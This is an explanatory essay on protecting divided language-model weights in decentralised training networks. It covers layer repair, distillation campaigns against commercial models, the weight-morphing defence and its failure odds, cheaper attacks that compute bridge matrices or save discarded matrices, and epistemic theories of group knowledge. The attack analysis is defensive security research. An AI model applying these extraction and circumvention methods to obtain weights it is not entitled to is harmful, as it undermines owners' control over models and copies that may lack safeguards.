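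Average scores can hide the loss of particular skills. Before any retraining, a small Llama model with two of its 16 layers removed had lost all of its ability to call software tools but kept 43 per cent of its ability to follow instructions, according to *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026).

Missing stages leave gaps of consecutive layers, which can be the easiest kind to repair. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 53,000 shortened models. Without repair, the best layers to remove were spread out. When the researchers bridged each gap with a simple linear calculation, which needs no training, they formed a single block. But the researchers could choose which block to remove, while an attacker has to replace whichever stages are missing.

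Some layers are much harder to replace than others. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes adding random noise to one layer at a time in a model with 135 million weights. Training for 200 steps brought the model's perplexity back to within 10 per cent of its original value for six of the 13 layers reported, but not for the other seven. Noise in layer 11 did the most damage, raising the perplexity from 22.6 to 4,323. After 200 training steps it was still 176.

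The early layers of large models may be especially hard to restore. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied companies that give a customer most of a model but keep a few layers in sealed hardware. They tested whether the customer could replace the hidden layers by training on the model's answers. With only the last of Llama2-70B's 80 layers hidden, the rebuilt model averaged 78 per cent of the original's score. With the first two hidden, it averaged 22 per cent, no better than when all 80 were hidden. Most of that 22 per cent came from tests with only a few possible answers, where guessing earns marks, and the rebuilt model scored close to zero in mathematics and programming.

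However, these attacks were small, and most used 51,000 examples. With 500,000 examples, the score for a smaller Llama model whose early layers were hidden barely moved, from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent, while the score with only the last layer hidden rose from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 500,000 examples would amount to one four-thousandth of the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2. The attackers also started the hidden layers from random values, which Blagoev and colleagues found to work less well than starting from the weights of neighbouring stages. The experiment shows that early layers can't be recovered with almost no training, but not that replacing them would take anything close to a full training run.

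The contributors to Pluralis-8B lacked the first six and last six of the 32 layers, more than a third of the total. The results above suggest that these include some of the hardest layers to replace. The 20 layers they had could still give them a head start. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) reports that a model of a different design learned much faster when it started from trained Llama layers than from random weights, and was still ahead on every test after 28,000 steps.

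All of this assumes that the fragments fit together. A network can deliberately make fragments from different times incompatible. In the tests reported by *Unextractable Protocol Models*, getting such fragments to work together took at least 60 per cent as much training as starting from scratch, though a faster method may exist here too.

### Copying a model from its answers

Rainbow was easier to complete with a record of the finished agent's moves. A language model's answers are a similar record, and anyone who can question the model can collect them. Training another model on those answers is called distillation, and it requires none of the original's weights.

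Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

Distillation copies what a model does, but the copy will generally have different weights. Someone who only wants the model's abilities therefore doesn't need the original weights. A model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how researchers recovered the complete last layer of commercial models from their answers alone.

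In 2026, American companies reported large-scale distillation of their models. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

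The US government supported the companies. An advisory of 8 September accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Others dispute the charges. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of the Chinese company SenseTime's research institute, who attributed the accusations against Alibaba to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said that distillation is common throughout the industry.

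How closely the copies matched the original models is much less clear. The number of exchanges measures how much material someone collected, but not how much a model improved by training on it. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

The companies that Anthropic accused in February already had capable models, and according to Anthropic they wanted Claude's answers to improve them. Starting from nothing is much harder. When Huang and colleagues hid all 80 layers of Llama2-70B, the attacker had to train a model from random weights on 51,000 examples, and that model did little better than guessing. The largest campaign Anthropic reported had about 300 times as many exchanges as the largest set of examples in those tests, and the company behind it could build on a working model. Distillation is therefore most useful to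 those who already have a good model and the computers to train it.

Answers also help someone who already has part of the model's weights. Huang and colleagues' attackers came closest to the original model, reaching 96.9 per cent of its average score, when they had every layer but the last and could train on half a million examples. In a divided network, contributors who are also customers may be best placed to copy the model.

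### What keeping the weights divided is worth

A network like Pluralis' has to sell access to outsiders to pay its contributors. Customers send questions and receive answers through a gateway. They can use every answer they buy to train another model, and dividing the weights into more fragments doesn't prevent this.

Anthropic controls its own gateway and can close accounts, yet it still reported distillation campaigns of many millions of exchanges. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct collection of answers fairly simple to stop. Buying conversations from third parties is harder to prevent, because the buyer doesn't need to use the gateway. A network that excludes one company can't stop its other customers from selling that company their transcripts.

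Keeping the weights divided still makes a model much harder to copy. Anyone with the complete file can duplicate the model exactly in the time it takes to transfer the file, including abilities that no customer has ever used. A distilled copy has only what its maker drew out through questions. Making one also takes time, computing power and usually a good model to start from, and the original may have improved by the time the copy is finished. For contributors who want to recover the cost of training, that delay may be enough. Their power to exclude others is then a temporary lead over competitors, which shrinks as distillation gets cheaper.

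A delay is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous capability. Reading the weights of the 20-stage network still takes 20 owners, but one well-funded customer may be able to build a model that does much of the same work. That customer could run it, change it and give it away without any owner's consent, and it would keep running even if the ten owners of a stage later shut the network down. Anthropic also warns that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

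## Changing the weights so that collected fragments do not fit

One patient person could read the whole model in the 20-stage network without 20 owners acting together. They could join with a single computer, copy the fragment they receive, leave, and return under another name until they had seen every stage. When a network is only used to answer questions, its weights stay fixed, so a fragment copied in January still fits one copied in June. During training the weights keep changing, so old fragments go out of date, fastest near the beginning.

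Pluralis-8B gives a rough idea of how long such a collection would take. Avraham and colleagues report that successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours for a place, and that 106 of the 208 who got in were admitted again later. An admission program assigned each of them to one of the five middle stages. If the assignments were random, a contributor who left after copying each fragment would need about 11 visits to see all five stages, and would spend just under three days waiting. They would still lack the first and last stages, which only Pluralis ran.

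*Unextractable Protocol Models*, which eight Pluralis researchers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes a defence in which the network keeps changing the weights on both sides of every stage boundary without changing the model's answers. Fragments then fit together only if they were copied at the same moment. Shamir's method of renewing shares works on the same principle.

### Why contributors need the model to stay in the network

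The reason for all this is money. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for models with trillions of weights, because they cannot recover what the work costs them. Grants are one alternative. They paid for BLOOM, which was designed by a coalition of 1,000 researchers and took 117 days and about €3 million to train. But the funders can then decide which research goes ahead, and each grant covers only one model. Contributors could instead be paid a fixed fee, but somebody must raise the money first, and people paid by the amount of computation have no reason to care whether the model is good.

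Long would pay contributors with a share of the model. They would earn credentials in proportion to the computing power they supplied, perhaps with extra for those who joined early, when nobody knew whether the model would work. Each credential would pay for one use. The network would then absorb it and issue a new one to the people who trained the model, who could sell it. Credentials have value only if nobody can use the model without one, so a single leaked copy of the weights would make them worthless.

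Economists call a good excludable if its seller can deny it to people who don't pay. *Unextractable Protocol Models* measures how well a network can do this with an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing power an attacker needs to obtain an equally good model ÷ computing power needed to train the model from scratch.

The numerator includes what the attacker spends on taking part in the network and on any later training. The ratio is close to 0 if the attacker can copy the weights, and 1 if they have to start from scratch. It resembles the hardness that Martic and colleagues measured, but it covers every way of getting the model, not just replacing a missing part.

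Long had set a stricter standard in 2024, under which no person or group could extract a usable model for less than the cost of training it, which requires a ratio of at least 1. The 2025 researchers consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely to put extraction out of attackers' reach, because a tenth of the training cost is still a very large sum. This applies only to models that are very expensive to train.

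### Matrices that cancel out

Suppose that one stage ends by multiplying its activations *X* by a table of weights *V*, and the next stage begins by multiplying the result by another table, *U*. Together they calculate *XVU*. A table of numbers is also called a matrix, and an invertible matrix *T* has a partner, *T*<sup>−1</sup>, that undoes it. Multiplying by both changes nothing, so

XVU = XV(TT<sup>−1</sup>)U = X(VT)(T<sup>−1</sup>U).

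The first stage can therefore replace *V* with *VT*, and the second can replace *U* with *T*<sup>−1</sup>*U*. To carry out this morphing step, the first stage picks *T* at random and sends it to the second, and both discard it after updating their weights. This changes the activations that cross the boundary, but the second stage's first multiplication still produces the same numbers as before.

In the example below, single numbers stand in for the matrices. The first stage multiplies by 6 and the second by 4, so together they multiply by 24.

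| Step | Random number | First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

Someone who copies the first stage at step 1 and the second at step 3 has 12 and 0.8, which multiply to 9.6. To get back to 24, they must multiply by 2.5, the product of the random numbers from steps 2 and 3. They know the number from step 3, because they had a place in the network then, but not the one from step 2. If the visits had been only one step apart, they would have known every number they needed. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps for a place.

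With matrices, the missing factor between steps *t* and *t′* is the product *T*<sub>t+1</sub>…*T*<sub>t′</sub>, which the researchers call the bridge matrix. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models they tested, passes 2,048 numbers per token from layer to layer, so each of its bridge matrices has about 4.2 million entries.

The researchers mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector (a list of numbers) without changing its length. These matrices are easy to invert, and rounding errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Errors can grow exponentially with matrices that also stretch the vector. The network draws each rotation uniformly at random, so an attacker has no pattern to exploit.

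Language models repeatedly rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard length, and a stretched list would give the wrong result. The researchers add another table so that this step still uses the original length. At least one side of every boundary must also have real weights to mix with the random matrices. Otherwise the tables there would contain only those matrices, and an attacker could delete them.

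### Why all the stages must come from the same moment

In a simple network, someone could attack each boundary separately, because the matrices at a stage's left boundary affect only its opening weights and those at its right boundary affect only its closing weights. They could visit the stage twice, first at about the same time as its left neighbour and later at about the same time as its right neighbour. They could then combine the opening weights from the first visit with the closing weights from the second, and work through the network one pair of neighbouring stages at a time.

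Language models prevent this because they are residual networks. The path that carries a block's input past the block, called a skip connection, normally has no weights. After a morphing step, the input arrives in a form that depends on the left boundary and has to leave in a form that depends on the right one. The path therefore needs a table *Q* to convert between them, and each step changes it to

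Q<sub>new</sub> = T<sub>left</sub><sup>−1</sup> Q<sub>old</sub> T<sub>right</sub>.

Nobody can separate *Q* into a part for each boundary, so a copy of the stage fits only neighbours from almost the same moment. Those neighbours' own tables tie them to the next stages, and so on along the whole chain. An attacker who converts a fragment across a single step can still make copies from one step before or after fit. All 20 copies must therefore come from three consecutive steps.

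### The odds for a patient attacker

*Unextractable Protocol Models* also calculates how likely an attacker is to succeed. The attacker controls a share *p* of the nodes in a network that has *S* stages, with *R* replicas of each, and runs for *T* steps. At every step, the network refills all its places at random from a much larger pool of nodes.

Any given place goes to somebody else with probability 1 − *p*. The attacker misses a stage altogether if this happens for all its replicas in every step, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>RT</sup>. Without morphing, the chance of seeing every stage at least once is therefore

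[1 − (1 − p)<sup>RT</sup>]<sup>S</sup>.

With morphing, the attacker has to see every stage within three consecutive steps. The chance of doing so in any particular three steps is [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3R</sup>]<sup>S</sup>. There are *T* − 2 such periods, so the overall chance is

1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)<sup>3R</sup>]<sup>S</sup>)<sup>T−2</sup>,

or about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)<sup>S</sup> when 3*pR* is small. Patience is now worth much less. In a 20-stage network without morphing, an attacker who stays twice as long multiplies a small chance of success by about a million. With morphing, the chance only doubles.

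The following figures are for the network with 20 stages, ten replicas and a morphing step every 30 seconds. At that rate, a million steps take 347 days.

| Attacker's share of nodes | Time to even odds without morphing | Chance in a million steps with morphing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 2.8 hours | about 3 in 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 per cent | 17 minutes | about 2 in a million |
| 2 per cent | 8 minutes | 13 per cent |
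| 5 per cent | 3 minutes | near certainty |

Skip connections provide much of this protection. If an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the nodes could work pair by pair, they would have an even chance of success after about 32 hours.

The protection weakens quickly once the attacker holds more than 1 per cent of the nodes. The researchers assume that most participants are honest and warn that security weakens if a large portion are not, but in this example the attacker almost certainly succeeds even when 95 per cent of the nodes are honest. Increasing the replicas per stage from ten to 20 also raises the chance of success for an attacker with 1 per cent of the nodes from 2 in a million to 12 per cent.

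The calculation counts only complete sets of all 20 stages. On the same assumptions, an attacker with 1 per cent of the nodes would almost certainly see 15 of the stages within three steps at some point in the year. Ordinary language models that lost a quarter of their layers recovered much of their ability after brief retraining. The researchers did not test whether a morphed model could be patched this way, but it would probably be harder because the activations on the two sides of a gap have gone through different random matrices.

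All these figures assume that the network reassigns places at every step. A real network would avoid that, since every new node has to download a fragment before it can work. The researchers recommend that nodes keep their stage and that free places go to the nodes that have waited longest. If places stay fixed, an attacker with 5 per cent of the 200 places holds ten, too few to cover 20 stages. Even an attacker who withdrew 20 nodes together and rejoined every three steps for the whole year, with random places each time, would have about a 2 per cent chance of covering every stage. Whoever assigns the places could make that chance much higher or lower.

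### What morphing costs

The researchers tested two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 500 million weights and Llama 3.2 with a billion. After 10,000 morphing steps, the perplexity of both had changed by less than 0.01 when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers. At one step every 30 seconds, 10,000 steps are three and a half days of use.

Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, but at that precision rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. The researchers solved this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, applying each matrix to that copy, and loading a rounded version into the processor. The models then stayed stable for all 10,000 steps. Based on their estimate of the rounding error, the method should also work for a million steps.

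On one Nvidia A100 processor, a morphing step every 30 seconds made Llama about 3 per cent slower and used 10 per cent more memory. Sending the matrices added 0.1 per cent to the network traffic when the activations were uncompressed. Pluralis-8B compressed its activations a hundredfold. With that compression, matrices sent at full size would add about 10 per cent.

Morphing can also run during training. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on 1.9 billion tokens each, with a step every 500,000 tokens. The table shows the final error on text the models had not seen.

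| Model | No morphing | Rotations only | Rotations with moderate stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.74 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.16 | 3.17 | 4.48 |

Pure rotations made no meaningful difference but added 1.6 per cent to the training time. Stretching clearly damaged the models, especially the largest one.

Morphing restricts how a network can train. AdamW, the method Pluralis-8B used, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the corrections and one of their squares. After a morphing step, both would have to be converted to match the new weights, but the second cannot be, because squaring removes the plus and minus signs. The researchers instead used a method called Muon, which needs only the first average.

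All these tests ran on single machines. Morphing requires every replica on both sides of a boundary to apply the same matrix at the same moment, but on the internet, nodes drop out in the middle of an operation. In Pluralis-8B, at least one node often failed completely to average its weights with the others. A replica that missed a morphing step would produce nonsense until it caught up. The tests do not show how often that would happen or how much it would slow the network.

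### Repairing mismatched fragments

An attacker with a full set of mismatched fragments could try to repair them by training. To find out how much training the fragments would save, the researchers treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a stage and combined layers from different morphing steps. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. They then retrained it on ordinary web text and compared the amount of training needed with that for a model trained from scratch to the same level.

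Reaching a perplexity of 20, slightly worse than the original model's score of roughly 19 on the same text, took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 per cent. A full set of fragments therefore saved the attacker less than half of the computing power. The results were similar for the weights Meta published and for a version the researchers had trained themselves.

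These figures give an excludability ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, which is below Long's original standard of 1 but far above the 0.1 the researchers consider sufficient. Like the hardness figures, this ratio is only an upper bound. The layers themselves are undamaged, so an attacker could leave them alone and train only the missing bridge matrices between them, which in this model have about 4.2 million entries per boundary, out of a billion weights in total. In Martic and colleagues' experiments, freezing the surviving layers allowed one of the agents to be restored with less training, but the published tests of morphing cover only ordinary retraining.

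The amount of training may also matter. The longest comparison run used 20 billion tokens, while Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion. If repairing a model takes a similar number of tokens regardless of how long it was trained, the ratio would be much lower for a model trained that long. But repair could also take longer if later training makes the layers depend more closely on one another. Settling this would require tests on larger models with more training.

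For small models, even a high ratio offers little protection. The scheme works only if no attacker has more than a tiny part of the network's computing power. In the Pluralis-8B run, one startup supplied more than 40 of roughly a hundred nodes. Another company of that size could probably afford 60 per cent of such a run, or all of it.

### Cheaper ways around the defence

The researchers acknowledge an attack that would need almost no training. The activations at a boundary go through the same random matrices as the weights, so an attacker who sees the same input cross a boundary at two different times can compare the two versions and calculate the bridge matrix. This would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

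They reply that an attacker will almost never see the same input twice, because the network sends random pieces of a very large dataset, or different customers' questions, along changing routes. An attacker could try to force a match by sending false activations from another node. The researchers expect the network to detect this by comparing a node's output with its earlier output and with that of other replicas, and to expel the node before it can collect the second half of the match. They did not build or test such a detector.

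The reply is more convincing for training, where the dataset determines the inputs, than for answering questions. Once the network sells access, a contributor can also be a customer and choose what to ask. The network would then have to watch for suspicious questions as well as suspicious activations, and it couldn't treat every repeated question as suspicious, because many honest customers repeat questions too.

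Another weakness is that nodes are instructed to discard each matrix after use, but the owner of a home computer can change its software to save them. A node that keeps the same place for weeks takes part in every morphing step at its own boundaries. An owner who saved these matrices could convert fragments from one date to another at those boundaries, and the limit of three steps would no longer apply there. Fixed places stop an attacker from moving quickly between stages, but they also make it easier to build such a record. An attacker with several long-standing nodes might therefore need fewer places at any one time than there are stages. The published probabilities do not include this case, because they were calculated on the assumption that an attacker can convert a fragment only across a single step.

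### Owners who copy at the same moment

Morphing stops people from accumulating fragments over time, but not from copying all the stages at once. Twenty owners with one stage each could agree on a time, save their fragments and combine them into a working model. As with renewed shares, later changes would not affect their copy. The smallest coalition that can read the model is still 20 owners. Long's 2024 definition covered groups as well as individuals, and morphing does not meet that part of it either.

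Without morphing, however, the figure of 20 owners would mean very little, because one person with one computer could collect all the fragments over a series of visits. Morphing also makes the fragments that former participants keep almost useless to each other. Twenty people who left the network in different months could not rebuild the model from their fragments, although they could have if the weights had stayed fixed.

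Probably no public network has used the method. Avraham and colleagues describe it as an extension of their system and do not report using it for Pluralis-8B, and it does not support the way that model was trained. Pluralis's list of the research behind its networks does not include it. Even if Pluralis-8B had used the method, it would have protected the model only from contributors, not from the company.

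The method may also be hard to combine with the compression that made Pluralis-8B possible. A matrix that scrambles the 51 or so numbers sent for each token has only about 2,600 entries, compared with 4.2 million at each boundary of the Llama model, so an attacker would have far less to work out. Pluralis would also have to hide the directions that the stages share, or find another way to make the fragments incompatible.

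Reviewers for a leading conference accepted the research, but all eight authors work for Pluralis, whose plan to reward contributors with a share of the model fails if someone can take the weights out cheaply. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis had raised $7.6 million from investors led by CoinFund and Union Square Ventures, in a deal that gives them rights to a cryptocurrency if the company launches one. No outside group appears to have published an attack on the method. That is weak evidence that the method is secure, because it does not yet protect a valuable model and attackers have little to gain from breaking it.

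## What a group can know when no member knows it

Twenty owners who each hold three of the model's 60 layers can rebuild the whole model by copying their fragments at the same moment. One could say that the group had the model all along, although no member did. Logicians can make this precise by asking what follows from the members' combined information. Philosophers have argued about the more demanding question of whether a group itself can know something.

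### Distributed knowledge

The logical definition comes from the study of computer networks, where engineers often talk informally about what each machine "knows". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave the word an exact meaning. In this sense, a machine or person knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits its information. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits all the members' combined information.

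In symbols, *s* ∼<sub>a</sub> *t* means that person *a* cannot tell situation *s* from situation *t*. A group can tell two situations apart if any of its members can, so

s ∼<sub>G</sub> t exactly when s ∼<sub>a</sub> t for every member *a* of *G*.

The group *G* has distributed knowledge of a fact in situation *s* if the fact is true in every situation *t* for which *s* ∼<sub>G</sub> *t*. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) calls this the most common notion of pooled knowledge in the field and cites the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi for it.

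Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each see one bit, a number that is either 0 or 1. Ana sees 1, Ben sees 0 and Carla sees 0. They want to know whether the sum is odd.

| Who combines their information | Combinations still possible | Combinations with an odd sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 4 |
| Ana alone | 4 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 1 | 1 |

With Ben's help, Ana can narrow the possibilities to 1-0-0, which has an odd sum, and 1-0-1, which has an even one. Every other pair is also left with one odd and one even possibility. Only the three together can tell that the sum is odd, and they have distributed knowledge of this before any of them speaks.

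The number of people who must combine what they know depends on the fact. Ana knows on her own that at least one bit is 1. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) describes a case in which any two of three people have distributed knowledge of a fact, as they do with Shamir's shares when the threshold is two. Working out the sum of the three bits takes all three people, like recovering a secret with a threshold of three. In these terms, the smallest coalition that can read a model is the smallest group with distributed knowledge of its weights.

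### Common knowledge

If Ana collects the bits and sends the result to Ben and Carla in private letters, all three will know that the sum is odd. But Ben may not know whether Carla received hers. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about muddy children. Suppose Ana and Ben both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father announces this anyway and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Ana has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Neither child learned anything new about the mud from the announcement, but Ana learned that Ben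 also knew at least one of them was muddy. If the father had whispered it to each of them separately, they could not have solved the puzzle.

People need common knowledge when it would be disastrous for only some of them to act. Two generals will win a battle if they attack together and lose it if one attacks alone, and they can communicate only through a messenger who may be captured. No number of confirmations is enough, because whoever sends the last message cannot know that it arrived, so the plan would have to work without it. The same is then true of the message before it, and so on until there are no messages left. Halpern and Moses prove that people cannot reach common knowledge by sending messages that may get lost, and that, strictly speaking, practical computer networks never reach it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition of common knowledge, which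 can apply where the traditional kind does not arise.

Owners who want to copy a divided model need much less than full common knowledge. Even if the network morphs every 30 seconds, their copies only have to come from three consecutive steps, or about 90 seconds. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of common knowledge, enough for acting within a fixed period, are often attainable. Unlike a general who attacks alone, an owner who saves a fragment loses nothing if the others forget. Twenty owners could each save a copy at noon every day and find out later whose copies match.

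### Combining pieces of a model

When a model is split into plain fragments, 20 owners who each hold one of its 20 stages have distributed knowledge of all the weights. Any 19 of them do not, because many different sets of weights for the missing stage would fit what they have. They may still be able to train a replacement for that stage, so a group that only wants the model's capabilities may not need distributed knowledge of all the weights.

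With Shamir's shares, any group that reaches the threshold has distributed knowledge of the weights, and no smaller group does.

Morphed fragments are harder to classify. In the earlier example with single numbers, the mismatched fragments 12 and 0.8 could belong to almost any product. Fragments of a real model reveal more, because rotations leave some properties of the weights unchanged and an attacker knows that the correct bridge matrices must produce a model that predicts text well. Perhaps only a few sets of matrices do. If so, people with a full set of mismatched fragments already have the information they need for a working model, and lack only the computing power to find the matrices.

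By this definition, as Halpern and Moses put it, a machine knows roughly everything that follows from its information, however long it would take to work out. The owner of a server that stores a model under public-key encryption would therefore normally count as knowing the weights, since only one set of weights fits the encrypted file and the public key. Someone with too few of Shamir's shares would not, because no amount of computing would help. Halpern and Moses accept that other definitions suit other purposes, including one under which a machine knows only what is explicitly in its memory. The useful test for a divided model lies between these two definitions. It is whether the group could work out the weights for much less than it would cost to train the model again.

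*Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a network in which the full weights are never available to "any one participant". This claim is only about individuals, so it can be true even if the current owners together have distributed knowledge of every weight at every moment.

### Who learns what when members share

A group has distributed knowledge before its members share anything, and who ends up with it depends on how they share. Suppose Ana and Ben tell each other their bits, and Ana then exchanges everything she knows with Carla. Carla learns Ben's bit through Ana, so she and Ana now know all three bits and can tell that the sum is odd, while Ben knows only two.

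The same thing can happen with fragments. If one of 20 owners trades with the other 19 in turn, and both sides share everything they have each time, that owner and the last partner end up with the whole model. The first partner has only two fragments. All 20 owners are needed, but some may not know what they are contributing to.

Two papers make different assumptions about what outsiders notice when a group shares its information. In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016), outsiders can see that the group is meeting, but not what its members learn. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026), outsiders don't see the meeting either, so Ben does not find out that Ana and Carla have talked and has to allow for the possibility that they have. This better describes computer owners who can exchange files privately. If 20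 owners in a network of 200 have already rebuilt the model, the other 180 may have no way to tell.

### Information that members cannot share

Ågotnes and Wáng show that, under the standard definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of something that a member could not learn by talking to the others. For example, Ana, Ben and Carla have distributed knowledge of the statement "the sum is odd and Ana does not know it", because it is true in the only situation that fits all three bits. But Ana can never come to know it, because once the others tell her their bits, she knows that the sum is odd and the statement is false. Distributed knowledge is therefore often wrongly described as what the members would know if they talked to each other. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest thinking of it as what an outsider with access to all the members' information would know.

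Others tie distributed knowledge to communication. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) defines it as what the members come to know by sharing everything, without imagining an outsider. In *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) compare 12 definitions, which differ in how the members share information, how much they share, whether they take turns, and whether all of them or only one must learn the fact. Several are equivalent, but one disagreement remains, over information that the members cannot put into words. Suppose Ana can rule out one situation and Ben another, but no sentence in their language distinguishes the two. If they can share only statements, neither can tell the other what they know. If it is enough that the information exists, the group can rule out both situations, perhaps because its members could merge their databases or neural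 networks.

Sealed hardware creates a similar problem in practice. The chips in 200 homes may together contain every weight of a model, while the chips' owners cannot read any of the weights. Whether the group has distributed knowledge of the weights depends on whether its members are the machines or their owners. Owners who don't know each other's names, or who would never cooperate, face a milder version of this problem.

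Both readings are useful, for different purposes. Information that the owners have no way of combining should not count when judging whether they can read a model. But everything stored in the network matters when judging whether the model could leak, because an outsider who breaks into one machine in each stage doesn't need the owners to cooperate, or even to know that they have anything to share.

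A third possibility is that a group uses its information without ever bringing it together. Balbiani and colleagues trace the idea of distributed knowledge partly to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning. He said that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who cannot pass it all to a planner, but prices let them act on it anyway. A divided model works somewhat like this when it answers questions, since every stage contributes to the answer and no owner needs to see another's weights.

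### Whether weights are knowledge

Someone who has all of a model's weights knows billions of facts of the form "this weight is 0.013", but has not thereby learned any French, even if the model can translate it. Many philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. According to the PhilArchive abstract of Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), this distinction is usually credited to Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing how is an ability and knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. The paper itself argues that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

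On Ryle's view, a language model's weights are most naturally described as giving a computer certain abilities. Splitting the weights into fragments does not divide these abilities among them. A stage from the middle of the network cannot translate a twentieth of a sentence, because it can only turn one list of numbers into another, which is useless without the other stages. Twenty fragments on disconnected hard drives together contain all the model's information, but they do not provide its abilities until someone connects them.

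If knowing how is a kind of knowing that, somebody has to know the relevant truth, and it is not obvious who. The owners might not know any French. One could say that the model knows, but this raises the older dispute about whether a computer that follows a program can understand anything.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, makes the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese sitting in a closed room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the matching shapes in the book, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person does everything that a computer running a program does, yet understands no Chinese.

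A common response, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the notes, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside one person, who still would not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that this person's head would contain a second mind, whose thoughts the person could not access.

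A divided model resembles a Chinese room in which 20 clerks each have a few chapters of the rule book. Dividing the layers does not change the calculation, so the model gives the same answers as it would on a single machine. The division therefore does not favour the systems reply, even though no clerk could be expected to understand the conversation. Whether or not people agree with Searle, their view on whether a model understands Chinese should be the same for a divided model as for a whole one. This makes the question of whether a model understands anything separate from the question of who holds it.

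### Results that no one person can justify

Before satellite navigation, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of the US Navy ship Palau worked out its position. *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* (Faulkner, 2018) summarises the procedure. As the ship approached port, a team of eight fixed its position every three minutes. One man chose three landmarks from the charts and told the men on deck, who measured the direction of each. Another drew these directions as lines on the chart, marked the ship's position, and compared the depth printed there with a new measurement. The head of the department then told the captain where the ship was.

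On Faulkner's description, the man at the chart can see the ship's position he has just marked, and the captain hears it moments later. Nobody has all the evidence for it, because each man relies on measurements that others took. On this description, Hiller and Randall go too far in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* when they take this as a case in which the crew knows the ship's location and no member does.

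Pipeline stages depend on each other in the same way, and the last stage cannot redo the earlier work. Faulkner adds a case where the man at the chart is convinced that all the depth measurements are wrong. As long as he follows the procedure, his superior can still learn the ship's position from him. Likewise, a node's owner does not have to believe, or even see, the answers the network sends its customers.

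In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) found the same dependence in physics. His example is a 99-author article on short-lived particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. Five groups then analysed the pictures and found 47 relevant events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on a third of the analysis. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article had been calculated, and no single university could have done the experiment.

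Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

- A knows *m*.
- B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*.
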